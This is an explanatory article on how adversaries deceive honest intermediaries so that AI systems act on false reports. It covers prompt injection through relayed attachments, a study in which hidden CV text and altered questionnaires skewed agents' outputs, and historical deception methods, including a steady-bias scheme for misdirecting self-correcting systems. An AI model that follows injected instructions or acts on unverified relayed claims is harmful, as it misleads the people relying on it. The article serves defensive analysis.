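# False reports passed to AI systems through trusted people

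## Where AI systems rely on what people report

Many organisations use AI systems to sort, summarise or act on information that people send in, such as tips to an enforcement agency, requests to an IT help desk, notes about a patient, or sightings of enemy drones. The software usually cannot observe the events behind these reports. It has only the words, some data about the sender, and whatever other records it can search. Someone who wants such a system to act wrongly may therefore only need to deceive an honest person whose reports it relies on. That person then passes the falsehood on, and the deceiver never has to break into the system or contact it.

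Long before AI existed, intelligence services misled each other by passing false reports through go-betweens who believed them. That history supplies some of the best evidence on how the method works. Few studies have examined the AI version directly, so most of what follows comes from related problems and takes some care to apply to AI.

In a hypothetical case, a caller wants to take one of a company's servers offline. The caller poses as a technician from one of the company's suppliers and tells a support engineer that the supplier's monitoring has picked up signs that attackers control the server. The engineer believes this and files a ticket reporting a break-in. The company also runs an AI agent (a language model that can operate software tools as well as write text) with authority to isolate infected machines. The agent processes the ticket, which comes from a staff member in good standing,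 and shuts the server down, though nothing was wrong with it.

The caller is the *adversary*, who wants the system to act wrongly and shapes the information it receives. The engineer is the *intermediary*, a person the system trusts who sincerely passes on a report that an adversary has shaped. The ticket is the report, and the shutdown is the action. The *receiving system* is the agent together with the software and staff around it. The definition includes staff because in many companies a colleague would look at the ticket before any machine was shut down, and the risk depends heavily on whether that happens.

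The engineer mostly contributes credibility. The agent might well ignore an anonymous email making the same claim, but the ticket arrives under a real employee's login. Checks on the engineer's identity and honesty would find no problem, because the engineer is a real employee acting honestly.

In computer security, the caller's tactic is called *social engineering*, which means manipulating people, instead of machines, into revealing or doing something that serves the attacker. A familiar example is an email that imitates a bank and asks for a password. The victim of that email gives away something they should have kept, whereas the engineer is doing their job by filing a ticket about a suspected break-in. A company that discouraged such tickets would be less safe.

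### What a report can carry

The caller could get three different things into that ticket, and they call for different defences.

- A *false fact* is a claim about the state of the world, such as the claim that attackers control the server. The agent could often check it, for instance against the server's own logs, if someone has given it access and a reason to look.
- A *false attestation* is a false statement about identity, permission or past conduct that the system cannot observe for itself. The engineer might add that the caller works for the supplier, or that the operations manager has already approved a shutdown.
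- A *relayed instruction* is an adversary's instruction that reaches the model inside something the intermediary passed on. The caller might email a "diagnostic report" for the engineer to attach, with a passage in it that addresses the AI agent and tells it to shut down other machines too.

Relayed instructions work through *prompt injection*, in which an attacker places text in material that a language model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. This is possible because the model takes in its developer's instructions, the user's request and any attached documents as text, and nothing in the text itself reliably separates what the model should obey from what it should only read. The attacker can plant the text on a web page that the model will visit, or in material that a trusted person passes to the model, probably without noticing the text.

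Even if engineers completely solved prompt injection and the agent never followed an instruction from an attachment, it would still shut down the server, because it reached that decision by reasoning sensibly from a false premise. So progress against relayed instructions doesn't automatically help with false facts. Attestations have features of both. A note that the manager has approved the shutdown is a statement, not an instruction, but accepting it removes a restriction on what the agent may do.

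### Attacks that look similar

The adversary's simplest alternative is to lie to the system directly, for example by typing the false claim into the company's support chatbot. The usual defense is to check who is speaking and give strangers little authority. This defense fails when a trusted person passes on the false claim, because that person really is who they say they are.

In sensor tampering, the adversary falsifies a measurement, for example by broadcasting fake satellite-navigation signals to a ship, and the false data reaches the system without passing through a person who believes it. Having a person in the chain helps because the system can ask the engineer "how do you know?" and learn about the phone call. But it also adds a source of error, because people interpret what they hear, and "there are signs of a break-in" on the phone can easily become "there is a break-in" in the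 ticket.

Poisoning of training data happens earlier than false reporting. The attacker plants examples in a model's training data, which changes how the model behaves afterwards, possibly in many unrelated cases. A false report misleads the model about one situation without changing the model itself. The terminology isn't settled. Small Wars Journal's *Citizen Sensors* (2026), an article on apps for spotting drones, uses "data poisoning" for false reports from observers, which are poisoning in the machine-learning sense only if someone later trains a model on them.

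An adversary can also break in instead of deceiving a spotter. On the evening of 1 November 2026, someone interfered with Air Alert, a Ukrainian app that warns of air raids, and users received fake notifications. The developers said attackers had broken into the workstation of the operator on duty, according to 24 Канал's *Розробники "Повітряної тривоги" дали розлогий коментар про злам застосунка* (2026). The app's display of air targets returned on 13 November with new security measures, including a login through the government's digital-identity app, Diia, with confirmation through online banking, according to Ukrinform's *У застосунку «Повітряна тривога» відновили відображення повітряних цілей* (2026). A stronger login is a sensible response to interference from outside, but it would not have helped with the engineer's ticket.

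### The US immigration tip line

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) takes tips from the public through a web form, and a large language model has processed them since 2 May 2025. The main public description of the system is in the inventory of AI uses that ICE's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), released in January 2026. According to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, the agency bought the system from the software company Palantir. It runs on commercially available models, with no extra training on agency data.

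For each web tip, the model produces a recommended case category and a short summary, which DHS calls a BLUF (military shorthand for "bottom line up front"). The summary is always in English. If the tip is in another language, an analyst can click a button to translate the tipster's full description of the violation into English. The model can recommend only categories from a fixed list, which limits the damage a relayed instruction could do at that step, but the summary is free text and has no such limit. The categories also affect the order of work. DHS lists as one benefit that staff can more quickly "identify and action" tips that the model recommends for urgent categories.

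The inventory entry implies that a person normally reads the original tip before anyone acts on it. DHS writes that the summary gives analysts a general understanding of a tip "before they review its details". However, DHS states no rule that an analyst must read the whole tip before acting. For a tip in a language the analyst doesn't know, the "details" would presumably be a machine translation.

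The tip tool is not labelled "high-impact" under the current federal rules. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) explains that an AI use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. High-impact uses must meet minimum standards of risk management. The rules presume that law-enforcement uses are high-impact, but agency officials can decide otherwise. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that 35 of the department's law-enforcement uses carry the label. Leaving the tip tool unlabelled seems defensible if analysts really do decide from the tips themselves, but much less so if they decide from the summaries on busy days.

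Little other information is available. Hendrix (2026), in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, found that the risk management fields were more than 80% empty across the whole inventory, and cautioned that nobody had independently verified the department's statements.

A tip line is a likely place for a false attestation, since many tips are claims about another person's past conduct. Someone with a grudge can start a rumour, and a neighbour who believes it can report it in good faith. If the neighbour writes "I heard from a friend that...", those words are the most useful part of the tip for judging it, but a one-line summary could drop them. It is unknown whether this has happened at ICE. The published descriptions of the tool cover what it produces and include no case of a false tip misleading it.

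### Help desks and clinics

Ticket systems like the one in the server case are common. Help-desk software can use a language model to summarise a ticket, guess its urgency, and route it to the right team, and software projects use similar tools on "issues", the bug reports and requests that users post. If the model only labels and routes tickets, a technician will normally open the original before changing anything, although the label may affect whether that happens in ten minutes or next week. A model that can act on its own, like the hypothetical agent, may change the server before any person reads the ticket, and someone may read it only when investigating an outage.

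Doctors record in clinical notes what patients say about past illnesses, current medicines and prescriptions from other clinics, and they have no quick way to confirm much of it. If a patient invents a history to obtain a controlled drug, the patient is the adversary and the doctor is the intermediary. The receiving system is any software that later uses the chart, for instance to summarise it for the next doctor or to check a prescription against it. By then, the patient's claim may look like the doctor's own finding because it appears in the doctor's note.

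AI "scribes" add a step by drafting the note from a recording of the consultation. The doctor, who heard what the patient said, is supposed to correct the draft before signing it, but the next reader usually sees only the note. The help desk and clinic examples show where a false report could enter, but they are not evidence that adversaries are entering false reports this way.

### Ukraine's reporting apps

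Ukraine has probably run the largest experiment in using civilian reports to make urgent decisions. In March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded, the Ministry of Digital Transformation launched eVorog ("e-Enemy"), a Telegram chatbot that lets citizens report Russian troops and equipment. It had received more than 450,000 reports by December 2022, according to The Economist's *How a chatbot has turned Ukrainian civilians into digital resistance fighters* (2023). Some led to quick results. In September 2022, for example, residents of occupied Kherson reported a warehouse where Russian forces kept vehicles, and a strike destroyed it the next day.

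Some people who send such reports are passing on what others saw. Business Insider's *Ukrainian Citizens Are Using a Bot to Help Spot Russian Troops* (2022) describes two of them. Sofiya Danylova, an editor in Kyiv, used an early version of the chatbot to upload videos that family friends had taken in a village on the Russian line of advance, because the friends didn't know how to use Telegram. Slava Churpita, who owns a bar in Kyiv, passed on a neighbour's sighting of possible drones and marked it as second-hand. Nothing suggests that either report was false, but both senders, like the support engineer, were vouching for something they had not seen, and a planted story could have reached the chatbot the same way. eVorog's designers evidently considered this, since the chatbot asks users whether they are the primary source.

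Officials have put more weight on verifying users' identities. The earlier chatbot had attracted a lot of disinformation from Russian bots, so eVorog requires users to log in through Diia. In Ukrinform's *Ukrainians actively helping Army via enemy spotting chatbot*, the minister responsible, Mykhailo Fedorov, argues that the information is of high quality because the login shows that it came from real Ukrainians, and not Russians "trying to impose hoaxes". The login does deal with the bots, which sent false reports to the system directly. But it doesn't show that the information is accurate, because a villager can log in and report a decoy they have mistaken for a tank.

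The better protection is for people to compare reports with other evidence. The Economist calls it crucial to match eVorog reports with other sources, because a mistaken strike could hit civilians. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, which runs a separate, anonymous chatbot, says it checked reports against drone and satellite data before sending them to the artillery. eVorog also received over 2,000 tips about alleged collaborators in a single month, and such tips are verified before they reach the SSU, according to Ukrinform's *Enemy-spotting chatbot in Ukraine boasts over 344,000 reports*. In these accounts, people are in charge of the checking, and there is no mention of an AI that reads the messages.

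AI processes civilian reports in Griselda, a system that Kyiv volunteers began building as a Telegram bot in March 2022. It now combines citizens' messages with satellite data, aerial reconnaissance, intercepted signals and hacked enemy databases. Militarnyi's *Ukraine develops intelligence system based on artificial intelligence* (2023) describes neural networks, four levels of verification, and a delay of 28 seconds between information entering the system and someone receiving it. In Lebedeva's *Turns chaotic data into goals for the Armed Forces* (2024), co-founder Dmytro Shamrai says that a human operator makes the final judgement on whether the information is good enough to pass on, and that the military then decides separately what to do with it. He adds that the process often takes a few seconds. The interview does not make clear whether the operator sees the citizen's own message or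 a processed version. Even an operator who can read a short message in a few seconds would not have time to call the sender and ask where the information came from.

Shamrai's account is also the closest thing to eyewitness evidence that adversaries have tried this. Shamrai recalled that in the first months of the invasion, the enemy often tried "in various ways" to direct Ukrainian forces to civilian targets. This is one founder's general recollection. Shamrai did not describe a particular false report or a strike that resulted from one, or say whether the Russians deceived real civilians, as in the engineer's case, or posed as civilians themselves.

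AI's role is clearest in ePPO, an app for reporting missiles, drones and aircraft. A user who sees or hears one picks the type of object and presses a red button, and the phone supplies the location. A mark appears on the maps of air-defence officers across the country two to seven seconds later, co-developer Gennady Suldin said in Rubryka's *Seven seconds from smartphone to air defense maps* (2023). AI then combines the marks into a probable route and predicts where the target will be in ten minutes. Users had made more than 4 million reports by December 2025, according to Small Wars Journal.

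An ePPO report contains no text, and the developers don't describe anyone approving a mark before it appears. The human check comes at the end, when a crew looks for the missile through binoculars before firing. By then, the crew has already used the report to decide where to look, and perhaps where to drive.

In their accounts of ePPO, neither its developers nor the defence ministry mentions a false report. Suldin has said that the Diia login helps keep out false messages, including the enemy's, and has spoken of Russian hacking attacks on the system. Small Wars Journal warns that false reports could waste costly interceptors on cheap threats or on nothing, and recommends having many observers so that no single error counts for much. This helps against one careless or dishonest user but far less when observers share a mistake, because a decoy that sounds like an attack drone to one person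 will probably sound like one to others nearby.

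## How an honest person is led to report something false

An adversary can stage what people see and let them draw the wrong conclusion, as when spotters mistake a decoy for an attack drone. Other methods include leaving a document for the person to find, posing as a colleague or client, building a relationship over months, and getting an introduction from someone the person already trusts. All these methods differ in what the person could have checked before passing the story on.

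Most of the evidence comes from espionage and war and involves no AI. Many of the people in these cases were soldiers or intelligence officers, who expect enemies to lie to them. A support engineer has less reason to suspect a caller and less time to investigate, and so may be easier to deceive. But the caller has far fewer resources than a wartime intelligence service.

### What the person can check

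A staged scene is hard to detect because the person did see it. In February 1942 Germany wanted to move three warships out of the French port of Brest without British radar detecting them. German signals staff jammed the radar stations at the same time every day until the British operators blamed the interference on the atmosphere. They made the same assumption on the day of the breakout, and the ships escaped, according to the US Army's *FM 90-2 Chapter 1*, part of a manual on battlefield deception. The operators had observed real interference but only assumed its cause. An operator with doubts could have tested the equipment or called another station, but that station would probably have had the same trouble.

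A planted document gives the finder a physical object to examine. In the North African campaign, the British printed a false version of a map showing how difficult the ground was for vehicles, and left it in an armoured car for the Germans to capture. According to the army manual, the Germans believed the map and drove over rough ground towards a ridge that the British could defend well. They could have compared it with other maps of its type, which both armies valued, but they had to assume that it had reached them by accident.

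People may trust such a find more because they worked for it. According to the manual, successful deceptions often required the target to make some effort to obtain or interpret the evidence. An accidental find also seems to rule out a motive to deceive. Godson and Wirtz (2000), in *Strategic Denial and Deception*, note that diplomats, academics and business travellers make convincing carriers of information they come across in their ordinary work. A traveller who overhears something at a conference will report it sincerely, and may never consider that someone meant them to hear it.

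Impersonation is in principle the easiest of these methods to check, because the real colleague or client exists and someone can ask them. The engineer in the server case could have hung up and called the supplier on a number already on file. Without that call, the engineer is relying on the caller's voice, manner and knowledge of the company, all of which an impostor can prepare. Even with the call, the engineer would learn only who had been speaking, and a real technician at the supplier could be passing on someone else's lie.

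An adversary who builds a relationship with someone supplies true information first. The person checks it, finds it correct, and starts to check less. By the time the false report comes, the person assumes that the source's aims have not changed. Double agents in the Second World War gained trust this way.

A person introduced to a source can confirm that the introducer is real and sincere, which is usually the case, but rarely knows what the introducer did to check the source. Each person in a chain of introductions may assume that someone earlier did the checking. This is roughly what happened with Curveball, the Iraqi source behind a notorious American intelligence failure.

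### Why expected falsehoods are easy to plant

Around 1980 the CIA's research office collected rules of thumb about deception and compared them with historical cases. One rule, which the army later adopted in its manual, is *Magruder's principle*, named after the Confederate general John B. Magruder. It holds that making an enemy keep a belief is generally easier than persuading them of a new one. The manual's main example is the Allied invasion of Normandy in 1944. Hitler and almost all of his senior military advisers thought that the Allies would probably land near Calais. The Allies knew this from intercepted messages and designed their deception to strengthen the belief.

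The manual also draws on a database of historical cases. In 110 of 131 cases (84%), the planners had fitted the deception to something the enemy already believed, and surprise was more likely when they did. *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981) gives similar figures from the historian Barton Whaley, who studied 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where someone attempted it, and 79% of the cases exploited the target's preconceptions. The average attempt probably succeeds much less often, because historians mostly write about deceptions that mattered, and deceptions that nobody believed leave few records.

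Heuer, a former CIA officer, explained the pattern with findings from experimental psychology. People need more evidence to recognise something unexpected than something expected. They also form an impression early, when the evidence is still vague, and then fit later evidence to it. This is especially easy when information arrives a little at a time, because no single item is enough to change anyone's mind. American analysts said that before the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 they had hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's and never considered the evidence as a whole.

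People do consider whether a source is reliable, but then they tend to accept or reject its report outright. If they accept a report that has an 80% chance of being accurate, they go on to reason as though it were certain. If a conclusion depends on two such reports, the chance that both are accurate is only 64% (0.8 × 0.8, if the errors are independent). When someone writes that conclusion down, the next reader may not be able to tell that the reports behind it were uncertain.

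People also overlook missing evidence. In one experiment that Heuer describes, researchers showed people a diagram of everything that might go wrong in a complex system, but removed parts of it for some of them. Those people failed to notice gaps that should have been easy to recognise. The engineer in the server case might likewise not think to ask why the company's own monitoring had raised no alarm.

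People may also keep believing a lie after it is exposed. Researchers asked people to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones and gave them scores unrelated to their answers. Even after the researchers explained this, people kept their false impressions of how well they had done. Heuer suggests that people build a causal story around a piece of evidence, and that the story still seems plausible after the evidence is discredited. An intelligence officer who learns that an agent was under enemy control may therefore go on believing what the agent reported.

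These findings come mostly from laboratories. Heuer acknowledged that they are difficult to apply elsewhere, and he had only modest support for doing so, from discussions with experienced analysts in training courses and small classroom repeats of several experiments. The findings are still a reasonable explanation of the historical pattern, and little about them is specific to spies.

Heuer's remarks on watch offices apply fairly directly to drone spotters, security staff and people who send in tips. People whose job is to look for a particular danger tend to overestimate how likely it is. It should therefore be easy to convince them that the danger has arrived, but hard to persuade them that nothing is happening. An adversary can overcome that resistance by raising false alarms until they stop reacting. In the CIA's historical cases, deceptions that included false alarms achieved surprise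 92% of the time, compared with 67% for those that didn't.

Heuer doubted that being more suspicious would help much, because a suspicious person still has to decide which evidence to reject, and will tend to reject whatever doesn't fit their expectations. Whaley found ten cases in which an enemy had obtained detailed military plans before an attack. The enemy accepted all five sets of plans that were fabricated, and rejected as fakes four of the five that were genuine. Ten cases are too few for the exact proportions to mean much, but they show that both kinds of error happen. In 1977 Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem, which was sincere, was most likely a cover for an Egyptian attack.

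People also sometimes believe a claim because it is convenient. Godson and Wirtz describe a British naval officer who inspected German disarmament in the 1920s and later told his German counterpart that he had believed none of what he was told. The Germans had merely made their account plausible enough to accept. He was not sincere, so he is not an intermediary in the sense used here, but his superiors could not have known from his reports that he disbelieved the account.

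### Curveball

In early 2000 an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum in Germany, codenamed Curveball, began to describe secret mobile factories for making biological weapons. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, largely on his word. Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found no evidence that the factories had existed.

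Germany's intelligence service controlled the source known as Curveball and gave what it collected from him to the Defense Intelligence Agency, a Pentagon spy agency, which passed it to other US agencies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. The Germans refused to let the Americans question him, saying he would not talk to Americans. The Pentagon unit that received the material had circulated almost 100 reports by September 2001. It did not try to establish whether he was telling the truth, because its officials saw the unit as a conduit and thought judging a source was the analysts' job.

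CIA analysts had no access to Curveball, so they checked whether the factories he described were technically feasible and whether his story fitted earlier intelligence. They concluded that the story was feasible and did fit. But he could have told such a story without having seen any of it, and only someone with access to him could have tested that properly.

Meanwhile the official wording became firmer. In December 2000 a US intelligence report described "credible reporting from a single source" and said that the agencies could not confirm production. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three biological agents. The estimate of October 2002 attributed the mobile factories to multiple sources. Three other sources had mentioned them, but in only one report each. The Pentagon unit had declared one of the three a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn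 his report, so analysts used it again.

The estimate also called Curveball "credible". The word apparently meant only that his claims were technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have taken it to mean that the man himself could be trusted.

Plenty of people had doubts about him, and few of those doubts reached the readers of his reports.

| When | The doubt | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
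| May 2000 | A Defense Department officer working at the CIA met Curveball once. He seemed to have a hangover, and he spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. | The officer told CIA colleagues informally. An email about the hangover reached operations supervisors on 4 February 2003. |
| Early 2001 | The Germans called him "out of control" and could not find him. | The CIA's weapons analysts learned of this, but analysts at other agencies did not. |
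| 2001 | Two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route his trailers supposedly took. | Analysts set the point aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites. |
| April 2002 | Another foreign service was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but said that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. | CIA analysts read the message and kept their confidence in him. |
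| Autumn 2002 | A representative of the German service told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator, and that the service would officially deny saying so. | The division chief recalled telling three offices, but thought it "no big deal" because he assumed there were other sources. |
| December 2002 | A manager in the same division argued at a CIA meeting that nobody had vetted him adequately. | A memo after the meeting led with the reasons to believe him and played down the doubts. It apparently went no further than the people involved. |

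On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim about the mobile factories to the United Nations Security Council. The division chief recalled warning the CIA's deputy director in person in the preceding days, and telling its director, George Tenet, by phone the night before, that the reporting had problems. Neither man remembered being warned. There is no evidence that CIA leaders passed the doubts on to Powell.

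After the invasion, analysts discovered that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said his office had started the programme. He had also been abroad in 1998, when, he claimed, he was present at an accident that killed 12 workers. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and the agency withdrew his reporting that May.

The reports went out through a formal system to everyone who needed them, while people shared their doubts at lunches and in meetings, emails and operational messages. The doubts became milder as they passed up through the CIA. Something similar would happen if the engineer in the server case told a colleague that the caller had sounded odd but left this out of the ticket. The Pentagon unit later began reissuing a discredited source's reports with a warning attached. Two years after the invasion, however, the agencies still had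 no electronic way to trace which finished papers had relied on which source.

The case also fits Heuer's account closely. Analysts remembered underestimating Iraq's weapons before the 1991 Gulf War, and they knew that Iraq had hidden things from inspectors. They could therefore explain the wall as another Iraqi trick instead of counting it as evidence against the story.

Curveball is much weaker evidence about what an adversary can achieve by directing a source. The CIA found no sign that anyone had told him what to say, and thought he had lied to secure asylum. In a 2011 interview, he said he had wanted to help bring down Saddam Hussein. He seems to have acted on his own in either case. Godson and Wirtz say a planned deception needs an overall aim, an understanding of how the target thinks, channels to reach the target, and feedback on the target's reactions. Curveball had a channel and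 a story that happened to suit his audience. A hostile intelligence service with all four could adjust the story as it went, though it would also have more people and preparations to keep secret.

Not everyone in the chain believed the story. The German representative doubted it in private, while his service officially stood by it.

### A partner's confidence

An adversary certainly directed the deception behind the bombing of a CIA base in Khost, Afghanistan, on 30 December 2009. Humam al-Balawi, a Jordanian doctor, blew himself up there and killed seven Americans who worked for the agency, his Jordanian handler and an Afghan. Jordan's intelligence service had arrested him earlier that year, believed that it had recruited him, and sent him to Pakistan to get close to al-Qaeda. He sent back material that seemed to show he was succeeding. The CIA had never met him before that day, and its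 staff let him into the base without a search.

The Jordanian handler was an intermediary who sincerely vouched for al-Balawi, a man working for the enemy, and he died because of the mistake. His assurance that al-Balawi was on their side removed a precaution. CIA officers could evaluate the material al-Balawi sent, but they relied heavily on Jordan to judge his loyalty. As with Curveball, there had been a warning. The CIA's own review found that a Jordanian officer had raised suspicions with a CIA officer weeks earlier, and that the CIA officer had not passed them on.

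A US strike in Yemen's Marib province in May 2010 may be another example. It killed Jabir al-Shabwani, the deputy governor, who was reportedly on his way to negotiate with members of al-Qaeda. Press reports the following year said that some US officials suspected Yemeni officials of feeding them misleading information to eliminate a political rival. No public evidence has settled the matter. If the suspicion is right, the Yemeni officials were the adversary, and the intermediaries were whichever American staff believed the information and passed it to the people who ordered the strike. Marib would then resemble the problem of false reports to AI more closely than Khost does, because the adversary would have used false information to direct someone else's weapon.

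### Impersonation at the help desk

Attackers can impersonate someone without the resources of an intelligence service. In April 2025 attackers broke into the systems of Marks and Spencer, a British retailer. The company stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks and expected to lose about £300 million in operating profit. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee in July that the attackers had got in by impersonating someone, and that a third party was involved. Press reports said that they had deceived an IT help desk. The company has not published a full account, so the public does not know what the staff asked or what they were told.

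A help-desk worker who resets a password for an impostor is in effect vouching that the caller owns the account, even if it doesn't feel that way. The login software has no other way to check. A ticket sent from that account would then look as credible to an AI agent as the engineer's did.

The help desk worker could call the employee back on a known number or ask the employee's manager. But callers have often lost the phone or password that would normally prove who they are, and the worker's job is to get them back to work quickly. Some desks may not check at all. In a lawsuit filed in July 2025, the American manufacturer Clorox alleged that its outside help desk, run by Cognizant, had reset passwords for a caller in 2023 without verifying the person's identity. Cognizant denies responsibility for the resulting attack.

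### When a person's own AI agent misleads them

People increasingly get their information from AI agents, so an adversary can also mislead them by corrupting something an agent reads, remembers or uses. The agent then gives its user a false answer. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested how often users notice. The experiment concerns an AI misleading a person, but a person who believes the false answer may then put it in a ticket, a clinical note or a report that another AI system relies on.

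Li and colleagues recruited 303 people online. Most had degrees, and most used AI regularly. Each completed three of nine tasks with an agent's help, in realistic workplaces with mock email, documents and code. Participants did not know the experiment was about security. In one task they had to choose the best job candidate, and hidden text in a CV changed the agent's ranking. In another, an altered patient questionnaire led the agent to write a medical report with a skewed diagnosis. A travel agent inflated one company's prices to push customers towards a rival. In trials before the study, the attacks worked on the main model 98.9% of the time.

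The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three warnings: a single disclaimer at the start, a small reminder beside every answer, or an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced suspicious output. Afterwards, the researchers asked a neutral question about whether participants had noticed anything unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing.

Overall, 14.1% of people noticed something unusual. The figure was 8.6% with the disclaimer, 20.0% with the reminder, and 25.0% with the alert. Far fewer could explain what had gone wrong: 2.7% with the disclaimer and apparently 17.2% with the alert. So about three-quarters of people noticed nothing unusual even when a dialog box stopped them at the right moment. A real alert would also be less helpful than this one, because a real system would first have to detect the attacks, which the researchers had planted themselves.

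Most people missed most of the attacks, though the exact percentages are unclear. Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people each, but their results give group sizes of 183, 60 and 60. They also compare 85 participants who noticed an attack, 28% of the total, with 218 who did not. The lower percentages may therefore be rates per task, while 28% is the share of people who noticed at least one of three attacks. Every task contained an attack, so the study didn't measure how often people would report something odd about an honest agent.

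The alert helped most when the answer was easy to check. The share of people who noticed rose from 6.3% with the disclaimer to 40% with the alert for cover letters, and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% for travel booking and from 9.3% to 15% for email. If the smaller group sizes are right, about 20 people did each task with the alert, so the figures for each task are rough. The pattern still makes sense, because a person can reread a letter in a minute, while checking an itinerary means looking up the prices again, which is the work they had given to the agent.

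Li and colleagues also argue that experts are more vulnerable because they judge the quality of the agent's work and forget to question how it was produced. Their evidence for this is weak, because the difference they found could easily be chance in groups of 69 and 114. With the disclaimer, 6.8% of technical professionals noticed something, compared with 9.6% of other users. The finding about confidence is more useful for deciding whose reports to trust. People who were sure they could spot problems with AI noticed something about as often as less confident people (8.0% and 8.9%). Some participants who had missed the attack trusted the agent more afterward because they took the warnings as a sign of a careful system.

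Participants rated the medical task as the most serious of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it. The study did not examine what they would have done with the results. A doctor who missed such an error in a real clinic might sign it into the patient's chart.

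## False impact reports and the V-weapons aimed at London

Some systems adjust their actions based on reports of earlier results. A gun crew that hears its shells are landing beyond the target will shorten the range, so an adversary who can falsify what the crew hears may be able to change where the shells land. British intelligence tried this on a large scale in 1944 and 1945, when Germany attacked London with V-1 flying bombs and then V-2 rockets, and asked its spies in Britain where the weapons were landing.

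The Germans trusted those spies, but the British controlled them. Unlike the engineer in the server case, the spies were not sincere intermediaries. The case also involves no AI, but it is useful because the Germans had much the same problem as an AI system that relies on tickets or tips. They could not see the impacts themselves and had to decide how far to believe people who could.

MI5, Britain's domestic security service, ran the spies through what became known as the *Double-Cross System*. It caught German agents or accepted their surrender, persuaded some to change sides, and supervised what they told Germany. Masterman (1972) wrote in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* that MI5 in this way "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". Masterman, an Oxford historian who had chaired the committee that coordinated the work, wrote the book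 as a secret report in 1945.

Some of the German officers who handled the agents and vouched for them to Berlin were probably sincere intermediaries. Masterman reproduces a message of December 1944 in which officers in Madrid plead for an Iron Cross for Garbo, a Spaniard who they thought was running a spy network for them in England. They wrote, and seem to have believed, that he had been in hiding for weeks, separated from his wife and children.

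### True places and false times

In June 1944 the Germans began asking the agents when and where V-1s had landed. R. V. Jones, a physicist in British scientific intelligence, later described the dilemma: true answers would help the Germans aim, but German aircraft might photograph the damage and expose false ones, and the British wanted to keep the agents credible for later deceptions. *Double cross*, a statistical study of where V-2s landed, quotes Jones's solution at length.

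Jones realised that a photograph would show where a bomb had fallen but not when. He also knew that agents usually got the place of an explosion about right but often got other details wrong, including the time, so a wrong time would not look suspicious. The bombs were already tending to fall short, landing on average near Dulwich in south-east London. He proposed that the agents pair the true locations of bombs that had flown further than usual with the times of bombs that had fallen short.

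Suppose that one bomb lands in north-west London at 10:00 and another lands in the south-east at 10:20. The agent reports an explosion at the north-western address at 10:20. A German officer looks up which bomb should have arrived then and concludes that it flew too far, when it fell short. Any correction the officer makes will shorten the range. A photograph of the north-western address would show damage where the agent reported it.

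Masterman gives a different account of the V-1 plan, which he says was to exaggerate the number of bombs falling in the north and west and, when possible, keep quiet about those in the south and east. Times mattered less because the Germans probably could not match them to particular bombs. The agents began giving false times with the V-2, because the Germans could calculate accurately when each rocket would arrive. They reported real explosions in central London, but with the times of rockets that had fallen five to eight miles short. Jones may have been describing what he proposed in June, and Masterman what the agents eventually sent. Masterman had the documents in front of him, though he says the Home Defence Executive designed the deception and his own side only supplied the channels.

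*Doodlebug Summer* (2014), a physicist's blog post, gives a third version, in which Garbo reported impacts accurately but mentioned only those in north-west London, in the hope that the Germans would mistake his selection for an aiming error. The post gives no source for this. Anyone who checked such reports one at a time would find them all true.

The agents could not usefully report a false location if Germany would soon learn the true one. Masterman explains that if a bomb hit St Paul's Cathedral, it would have been useless to report that it had hit a cinema in Islington. London's evening papers endangered the scheme by printing maps showing how many bombs had fallen in each borough.

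The Germans also had a source, codenamed Ostro, whom the British did not control. His reports were almost entirely false, but the Germans believed them. The British obtained these reports, plotted them on a map, and adjusted their own agents' reports so that the average location across everything the Germans received was where the British wanted it. A second source normally makes deception harder, but much less so if the adversary can read its reports and compensate for them.

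Another agent, Rover, was a Polish sailor who gave himself up to the British after the Germans recruited him. The Germans did not answer him at first, so he went back to the Polish navy. When they made contact, a British radio operator replied in his place. That operator died, and a second one took over, explaining the gap in messages by telling the Germans that a lorry had hit him in the blackout. By then the Germans were relying on the third person to use the name Rover. Masterman notes that Rover was useful for riskier lies because he had no connection with the other agents, so they would not necessarily fall under suspicion if the Germans caught him lying.

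### How false reports move a system that corrects itself

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from German records. Let *e* be the true average error in kilometres, positive if the bombs land beyond the target and negative if they fall short. Let *b* be the false bias in the reports, meaning how much further the reports place the impacts than they really were. The crew therefore hears that its error is *e* + *b*. After each round it corrects a fraction *g* of that reported error:

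*e*(next) = *e* − *g*(*e* + *b*)

Suppose the crew starts exactly on target, the reports exaggerate by 5 km, and the crew corrects half of the reported error each time.

| Round | True error before | Reported error | Correction | True error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 km | +5 km | −2.5 km | −2.5 km |
| 2 | −2.5 km | +2.5 km | −1.25 km | −3.75 km |
| 3 | −3.75 km | +1.25 km | −0.625 km | −4.375 km |

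The true error approaches −5 km. At that point the reported error is zero, so the crew stops correcting and believes it is hitting the target. A more cautious crew that corrected only a tenth of the reported error each time would reach the same point more slowly. The true error settles at −*b* for any *g* above 0 and up to 1. The adversary only has to keep the exaggeration steady and does not need to know how strongly the crew reacts.

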